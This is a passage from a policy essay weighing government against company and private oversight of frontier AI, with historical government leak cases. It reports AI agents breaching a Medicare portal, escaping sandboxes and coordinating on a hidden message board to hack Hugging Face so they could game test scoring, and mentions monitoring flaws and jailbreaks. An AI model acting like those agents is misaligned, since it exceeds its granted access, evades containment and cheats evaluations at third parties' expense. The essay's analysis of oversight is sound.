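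In South Korea, openness made the government look less competent. Students who had read the full account of the decision rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower, and those who had read the balanced description rated it 0.4 points lower. News of poor results lowered competence ratings by 1.06 points, while news of good results did not raise them. Ratings of honesty and benevolence did not change significantly in any of the experiments, which is surprising because one might expect an open government to seem more honest.

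Among the Dutch students, those who read about poor results rated competence lower than those who read about good ones, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper reports the overall effect in that experiment as significant, but the p-value of .158 is well above the paper's own threshold of .05, so this result deserves little weight.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that Koreans may be more disappointed to learn that their government is fallible, because Korean culture accepts larger differences in power. But the two countries' experiments also differed in topic and level of government, so culture is only one possible reason for the gap. The Korean groups were small, students are not typical citizens, and an experiment with a few web pages can't show how years of openness would affect trust.

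Openness might also build trust indirectly, because people know they could look at an agency's records even if they never do. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin) reports two survey experiments that tested this by making people aware of their rights under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. This awareness had no effect on trust in agencies or lowered it slightly. Earlier studies had found positive effects in some cases and negative ones in others, according to *Transparency and Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2016).

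None of these experiments involved an AI regulator, and AI testing may be an especially hard case. The most newsworthy result a testing unit can publish is that a model is good at something dangerous. If readers react as the Korean students did to poor results, an honest report could make the regulator look less competent, even though its job was to find the danger. Researchers could check this by showing people the same finding with and without an explanation of how officials responded.

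A fall in trust would not necessarily be bad. People who learn that a government has handled identity theft poorly, and trust it less as a result, are refusing trust intelligently, as O'Neill recommends. The experiments give officials reason to doubt that openness will make them popular, but they do not justify secrecy.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people's reading on Wikipedia changed afterwards.

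Penney studied 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by roughly a fifth after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

A simple average can mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013 to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, puts the immediate drop at over 30%. *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, where Penney was a research fellow, puts it at nearly 30%.

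The Signpost praised the study's careful method but noted that it counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the fall in the averages, but it is a less convincing explanation for a sudden drop in a single month.

A more serious challenge came after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis as evidence in its lawsuit against the NSA. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, written for the US Justice Department, argued that views of the articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, so the June disclosures can't have started the decline. Salzberg suggested that the Boston Marathon bombing might explain the April peak, and accused Penney of assuming a break in June instead of using the data to find when it happened. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in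 figures running to 2018, even after correcting the earlier ones for phone use.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that few readers would worry about being seen reading some of Salzberg's examples, such as the articles on Iran and Pakistan. Views of the 23 articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive rose until about June 2013, then dropped significantly and kept falling. The June drop remained when Penney replaced an unusually high April figure for "ammonium nitrate" with an average of the months on either side, but correcting that one article doesn't remove the April peak from the others.

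Each expert worked for one side of the lawsuit. The case ended in February 2023 without a ruling on Wikipedia's readers, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Wikimedia's appeal over the government's use of the state secrets privilege, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

Other research suggests a modest and perhaps brief effect. One study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%. Another, using data from the search engine Bing and the anonymous browser Tor, found that people changed their behaviour immediately but the change "faded quickly". Penney's own survey of 415 internet users gives only mild support for a big effect. Asked how likely they were to avoid the topics if they knew the government was watching, they averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the "unlikely" side.

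Page views also measure caution, which is different from distrust. A reader who avoids an article on car bombs may doubt the NSA's intentions but be very confident in its ability to see what they read. People might become similarly cautious about what they ask a chatbot if they learned that officials could read their prompts. To measure this, researchers would need records of ordinary use on both phones and computers from well before the news broke.

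## What can state oversight achieve that companies and private auditors cannot?

Supporters have several arguments for state oversight, each based on a different premise. Someone who thinks officials know little about AI can reject some of them and still accept that only a government can make a company answer questions.

### The arguments and their premises

The most familiar argument for state oversight is that the company that knows the most about a model also makes money by releasing it. The developer has the training records, the logs and the results of failed tests, but it may lose customers to rivals if it delays the release. The premise is that this interest sometimes affects which risks a company looks for and which it reports, even if nobody lies. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own definition of a "Critical" level of hacking ability and decides for itself whether a model has reached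 it. It does not always decide in its own favour. After early tests of its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. But outsiders can't tell from one announcement how many unwelcome findings the company did not disclose.

Another argument is that competition gives companies too little reason to protect people who aren't their customers, much as it gives a factory too little reason to clean up its smoke. Customers who dislike a company's terms can go elsewhere. But a hospital whose computers are broken into by an AI agent may have no dealings with the agent's developer, so the developer loses no business from it. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) This argument supports some kind of state action, but it doesn't show that officials need to inspect models, since a law that lets victims claim damages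 might be enough.

The power to compel companies belongs more clearly to the state. A legislature can require a company to hand over its logs and punish it for refusing or lying, whereas a private auditor can only ask. This power matters only if companies would otherwise hold something back when it is important. Nor does it mean the state must do the inspecting, because a law could force companies to admit private auditors.

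A government can also ask every developer the same questions and compare the answers. This is a special advantage only if developers won't provide comparable information voluntarily, and some already have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. However, a developer that refused to take part would have been missing from the comparison, and it might have had the most to hide.

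Governments have intelligence agencies, which may know what hostile states and criminal groups are trying to do with AI. These secrets could plausibly change how a good tester tests a model, but this is very hard to check because any success would probably stay classified. It is easier to see the value of a government's power to warn people and to act on its own warning with orders that no private auditor could give. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that after OpenAI agents got into several Australian government systems, the Home Affairs department ordered a stocktake of systems across the whole government to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

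Officials also answer to parliament, which can demand an agency's papers without waiting for a victim to come forward. Both officials and companies answer to courts, but victims can sue only if they learn what happened. Officials answer to voters as well, while a company's board answers mainly to its owners, though few people vote on the quality of AI testing.

### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the agency's online portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the model had trouble getting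 the figures, it accessed non-public files.

The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read individual patients' records. OpenAI's models also got into systems at three other Australian public bodies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

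The slow notification matters more to the argument about oversight than the damage does. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
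| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

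OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach that its own security team had already written up. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) noted that new Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. If the same deadline had applied to AI developers whose agents break into someone else's system, Services Australia would have learned of the breach about 26 days earlier.

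It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of old agent runs, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed it. Only better monitoring could have led to an earlier discovery, and a company is much better placed than a government to monitor its own agents. A regulator could require companies to do this, but it would still depend on what they found.

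The breach gives more support to the argument about the state's power to compel answers. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its public apology on 29 September, it said the model had accessed credentials. The company may have learned more in the meantime. Even so, for almost three weeks Services Australia had a reassuring account from the company responsible and, as far as the public record shows, no legal power to demand the logs and check that account.

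OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide whether to report breaches by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The Australian government did not handle the news very well itself. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

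Services Australia also has a poor record of reporting its own breaches. Australia's federal auditor found that from 2018–19 to 2024–25 the agency took 50 days or more after learning of a data breach to report it to the privacy regulator in 117 of 165 cases, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Many of these cases involved impostors who had tricked customers into giving up their logins, which differs from a hacked portal. But the agency had a legal duty to report and still usually took longer than the 29 days OpenAI took without one. A reporting law for AI companies may therefore achieve little unless somebody enforces it.

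The evidence here supports the argument about accountability better, though not completely. The public can see how slowly the government reacted because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister had to produce almost 100 pages of it. Members of parliament also questioned OpenAI at an inquiry. But the government has not published the full review it commissioned after the breach, apparently for reasons of national security. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation, saying that nobody had formally reported a crime.

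The government did publish the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It plans a new AI safety regulator that could fine companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents quickly. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the regulator would work.

### Britain's Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Its staff had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it, but two OpenAI models passed it that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

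The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. In earlier tests, the institute had planted a route that an attacker could find, but this time it planted none. Each model's only goal was to gain administrator control of the network's research section. The models had no login credentials or internet connection.

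GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short one more. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

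The institute disclosed the test's weaknesses. Its staff had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake started the models further inside the network than intended. The network was small, did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on, and had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

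Private testers publish results like these too. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An organisation deciding whether to replace its old servers could have learned from either source that models had become much better at hacking. The British government's main addition was advice on how to respond, which a body whose job is to give such advice published alongside the result.

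The institute can also compare companies. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and concluded that the recent gains in hacking were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In December 2025 it published a report on two years of testing. Its testers found a way around every system's safeguards, but protection varied between companies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

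This record is good evidence that public employees can run difficult tests and publish the results. It does not support the argument about compulsion, because the institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers to cooperate. Zero Energy is also not a very hard test of the institute's independence. A finding that a model is extraordinarily capable is alarming but also a kind of advertisement, and OpenAI had already raised the possibility that Astra was that dangerous. Publishing a finding that a company badly wanted to keep quiet would be better evidence of the institute's independence.

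### The Hugging Face investigations

Opponents of compulsion can point to what OpenAI did after a much larger incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the usual safeguards and placed the agents in sandboxes, isolated software environments that should have kept them off the internet.

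The agents got out and used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

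OpenAI disclosed the incident that month and presented some findings at a security conference in early August. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, it published a 38-page report. METR published a 91-page report the same day, written by two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. No government compelled either organisation to publish.

OpenAI's staff noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and the company admitted in its own report that these early signs could have prompted a faster response, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The outside investigators, who took no payment, spoke to OpenAI's staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, including their raw chains of thought. Their summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026),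 states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

A government inquiry might have revealed less about the Hugging Face incident than OpenAI did. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to let its lawyers answer questions as narrowly as possible, and it would probably not volunteer transcripts of its agents planning a crime. The Australian government has still not released its full review of a much smaller breach. Anyone who cares mainly about how much the public learns could reasonably prefer OpenAI's approach.

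However, OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could look at. They were to study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, mostly during the week from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone or whether the planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own computer systems.

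The three researchers also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators' own account of the scope agrees with its report.) They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. There was so much text that they used AI models to analyse it, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found these models "very credulous" about the reasons the agents gave for their actions. The researchers did not learn until their last day how the agents had organised themselves.

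Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the break-in at OpenAI itself, which might reveal more about how serious the problem was. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more worrying than the details of the attack. Those details are alarming, but the criticism is fair, because the public learned a great deal from the two reports about what the agents did to Hugging Face and much less about whether OpenAI can stop it from happening again.

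### What Anthropic and OpenAI now let assessors see

Since then, both companies have agreed to give more access to independent assessors, which are bodies outside government and the developer that test models or investigate incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools on roughly the same terms as its own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built.

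METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. That makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

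UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's assessors, with METR alone in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against the company, because large banks get whole teams with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he preferred the arrangement to having none. Bank examiners also have legal authority, so a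 bank can't end an examination because it dislikes their questions.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff it can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI must approve in advance the models and documents Transluce uses and the researchers it speaks to. Goodfire announced that it will have "deep access" but did not say what that covers.

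Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, and the headline goes too far, because an assessor who sees part of a company's work and publishes an honest account of that part is more independent than the company's press office. But the restrictions the article lists come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors themselves.

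### Access that depends on consent

A company that grants an outside auditor access can also limit that access. In October, METR published a proposal for a thorough assessment of how badly a developer's agents might behave. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work at OpenAI would be less extensive than the proposal.

Companies can also limit what the public reads. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a separate trial of close-up assessment. The researchers found several flaws in how the company monitors its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose anything it removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system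 in pilot review*. OpenAI told the assessors that it had fixed the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

Some of that secrecy was sensible, because a full list of flaws in a monitoring system would help an attacker or an AI agent evade it. A state regulator would also have kept much of this information secret. But a regulator with legal powers could have gone back to check the repairs whether or not OpenAI invited it.

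The risk that companies will withdraw access is more speculative, since these arrangements are only months old, but companies have revised voluntary safety promises before. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached one level of safety measures, it would define the next, including warning signs to test for. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the lower level without publishing those detailed warning signs for the higher one, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current policy did define which abilities would trigger the higher level. Revising a young policy this way may be reasonable, but a company can't revise a statute it finds inconvenient.

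Assessors who need a company's consent might also be less willing to criticize it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident noted that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". They still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so there is no sign that they held back. A less established assessor with one large client could find it harder to publish such findings.

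Voluntary disclosure also leaves outsiders unable to tell what companies have withheld. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants reporting to be mandatory, believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies choose whether to report such things. A developer that handled a similar incident badly and told nobody would not appear in any comparison of voluntary and compulsory systems. So although the Hugging Face reports show how well voluntary disclosure can work, they can't be used to estimate how often it works that well.

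The same objections apply to state testing in its present form. CAISI and Britain's institute also depend mostly on developers' consent, so a company could narrow their access in much the same way. The arguments for compelling access support passing a law, but legislators would still have to choose whether officials, private assessors or both should use that access.

### Do agencies have the staff?

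Officials gain little from the power to compel answers if they can't understand them. An agency without enough experts might approve a dangerous model, and that approval could make customers less careful than they would have been with no regulator. It might also delay a safe model because nobody on its staff could tell that the company's reassurances were true.

CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent leader make this a serious worry, and Australia may have a similar problem. The Australian government set up its AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. It now expects the institute to assess frontier models for the new regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the institute would find people to do this and how anyone would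 know they were capable. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times in September that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*).

Britain's institute is the best evidence that a government can overcome the problem. It built a test that needed expertise and understood the result well enough to explain its flaws. But the same staff misjudged how fast models would improve, having predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test. They are some of the most experienced public testers in the world, so a new agency should expect to make similar misjudgments.

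Private assessors are short of staff too. Anthropic's METR team has six people. The Hugging Face investigation had three, who had to hand much of their reading to AI models that too readily treated what they read as true. OpenAI employs far more experts than any of these bodies, yet it didn't find a June breach until August. So a lack of staff is a reason to give officials narrower tasks or more money, but not much of a reason to prefer private assessors.

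Some of the most useful oversight tasks need few specialists. An agency doesn't have to understand how a model works to set a 72-hour reporting deadline, fine a company that misses it or warn the owner of a hacked server, though it does need staff to read reports as they arrive. Judging whether an unreleased model is safe is much harder, and an agency would need people who could otherwise work for the companies they are judging.

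## Can governments keep sensitive AI information from leaking?

The US government has lost secrets at least as valuable as most of what an AI testing unit holds, and in two of the three best-known cases it took most of a year to notice. All three happened before governments began testing frontier models, so they are only indirect evidence of how careful CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute is. But two of the agencies involved were among the best-funded intelligence services in the world.

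### The personnel-office breach

In 2014 hackers stole files from security-clearance checks on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. CBS News described the attack as widely blamed on China's government. *Cyber Aware Case Study*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies (ODNI), says the files covered drug use, alcohol abuse, money problems and mental health treatment. The hackers also took 4.2 million personnel files and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

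OPM had learned from an outside tip in March 2014 that a hacker was in its network. It watched the hacker for about two months to understand the threat, and in that time the hacker copied manuals describing OPM's systems. On 7 May, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the first hacker on 27 May but did not know about the second, who took the background files in July and August. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the discovery of the theft to April 2015, about eight months after it happened, and the public announcement to that July.

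The manuals looked much less sensitive than the background files, but a witness told the committee that the manuals would help anyone seeking those files because they explained how the systems fitted together. A regulator's description of how a developer monitors its models could help a thief in the same way.

The harm from the breach will last for decades. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the files would be useful to China until the people in them "age off". Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that because OPM kept poor logs, nobody will ever know for certain which other documents the hackers took.

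The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM had misled the public about the damage. Republican staff wrote the report about an agency in a Democratic administration, so it should be read with some caution. But the intelligence office's case study also attributes the breach to poor security, and says requiring a login step beyond a password would have stopped the hackers' continued access.

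### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. It used the tool for more than five years. Officials considered telling Microsoft about the flaw but told the company only after the tool was stolen, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). The public record does not establish how long the theft went unnoticed.

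Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. About a month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using the flaw to lock people's files and demand a ransom. It infected computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft traced WannaCry's methods to the material stolen from the NSA.

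WannaCry's victims included England's public health service, the NHS, where it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. Five of those trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department put the cost of the attack at about £92 million, according to TechRadar's *WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92m* (2018).

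The NSA's leak was only one cause of the infections. The fix had been available for two months, and the auditors found that every infected NHS organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. The NSA's late warning to Microsoft therefore greatly helped anyone who installed the update. But Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* that the agency did not tell the public how serious the flaw was.

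An agency that holds a list of flaws found by an AI model is in a similar position, whether it plans to exploit them or only to get them fixed.

### Vault 7

In March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. An internal CIA task force concluded that an employee had stolen the tools in the spring of 2016. Senator Ron Wyden included a redacted excerpt from the task force's report in a letter to the director of national intelligence (Wyden, 2020).

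The employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The range is wide because no one monitored what users did on the network. Users also shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. Even so, the network met all of the CIA's security requirements at the time. An AI testing unit's assurance that it follows its own rules is therefore reassuring only if those rules are adequate.

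The CIA found out about the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the employee had quietly given the data to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". IOL reported that the leak made the CIA shut down some intelligence operations and alerted foreign adversaries to its techniques.

The task force thought with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks had not obtained the finished versions of the CIA's tools. The CIA kept these in a separate, better-protected folder of several terabytes, and the task force's reasons included the difficulty of moving so much data. Model weights can also be very large files, so limits on how much data can leave a building may work better for weights than for a two-page list of jailbreaks.

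Wyden complained that the intelligence agencies had been slow to learn from all this. In January 2019 the Department of Homeland Security gave other federal agencies ten days to add an extra login step to protect their .gov domain names. Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from such orders, and fifteen months later they still had not added the step.

### Have government AI testers leaked anything?

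No leak of a developer's secrets from CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute appears to have become public. That is only weak reassurance, because the CIA did not discover the theft of its Vault 7 hacking tools until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later.

The nearest thing to a leak happened at the British institute, AISI, in July 2026. While it was testing how well several models could hack, a few of the AI agents used their internet access to act against real people and organisations, and one tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agents had been doing this for three days when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) mentions no loss of developers' secrets and found no resulting real-world harm. It also says that the institute had no monitoring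 designed to watch the test as it ran, and detected the agents through a general alarm. Someone copying a developer's files slowly, over an ordinary connection, might not have set off that alarm.

CAISI may have less to spend on security than the British institute, which has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The CIA task force blamed the Vault 7 leak partly on the lack of a single officer responsible for securing systems. A unit with no permanent leader could easily have the same problem.

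Recent lapses elsewhere in government vary in seriousness. UK Government Investments, which manages the British state's shareholdings, disclosed in 2026 that it had exposed 51 officials' details for almost 40 hours, apparently because an employee had ignored security rules, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Uk, un data breach ha colpito l'agenzia degli investimenti pubblici*. Services Australia apparently learned of the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal only from OpenAI.

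The most worrying reports concern an exercise involving Anthropic's Mythos model. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses in sensitive government systems. Senator Mark Warner made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June 2026. According to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), he said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. Neither account explains how much access the model had at the start. If Warner's version is even roughly right, moving an AI test into a classified environment protects it less than people might assume. Collins's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister was similarly gloomy about the country's cyber defences that October.

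### Leaks at AI companies

Companies have had serious lapses too. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking. The same day, a group of outsiders who met on the chat service Discord gained access to it. They kept using the model until at least 21 April, when Bloomberg reported their access.

The break-in needed little technical skill. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's network location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic found no evidence that the intrusion had gone beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. The break-in was still embarrassing because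 the outsiders had the model before the US government's cyber defence agency did, as Tech Brew (2026) pointed out.

Anthropic was also slow to notice what its own models were doing. As early as April, Claude got onto the internet by mistake during some of the company's hacking tests and broke into outside organisations. Anthropic discovered this only in late July, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Anthropic's own secrets did not leak, but a company that fails to notice its models breaking into other organisations' computers might also fail to notice someone stealing its secrets. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) saw deep flaws in how frontier developers handle cybersecurity.

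The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and none appears to have become public since. The table compares how long other known incidents took to discover.

| Incident | Time until discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OPM background files, 2014 | About 8 months | A contractor on OPM's security team raised the alarm |
| CIA's Vault 7, 2016 | About a year | WikiLeaks announced it |
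| Outsiders using Mythos Preview, 2026 | Up to 2 weeks | The group told Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | About 3 months | Anthropic checked old records |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI checked old records |
| The British institute's hacking tests, 2026 | 3 days | The institute's own monitoring |

The government tester has the best record, but that record consists of one incident, and agents that act conspicuously are easier to catch than a careful spy. The public record also probably makes companies look more secure than they are, which skews the comparison with governments. Congress spent a year investigating OPM, and a court case made the CIA's report public, but a company that lost its model weights might never have to tell anyone.

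### RAND's security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote a report for RAND, an American research organisation, that gave the field a common scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the report, which identified 38 ways to attack the weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and assessed which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The scale has five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

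| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

On this scale, the CIA's network would have failed at SL3, because a single insider was enough to cause a leak. The security needed to meet each level also rises as attackers improve. GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed Britain's Zero Energy test, gives an amateur abilities that only a professional had in 2024, so a data centre that hasn't changed its security since then may now meet only a lower level.

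Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centres and model weights. CAISI and the British institute do not appear to have published theirs either. SL5 had no detailed standard until May 2026, when a first version appeared in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. So outsiders cannot make the comparison that matters most here, which is whether a typical agency is more or less secure than a typical developer.

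Without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, according to the RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Intelligence agencies know more than any company about how other states' hackers work. A developer that keeps officials out entirely removes one possible source of leaks, but it may lose the help it needs against the most dangerous thieves.

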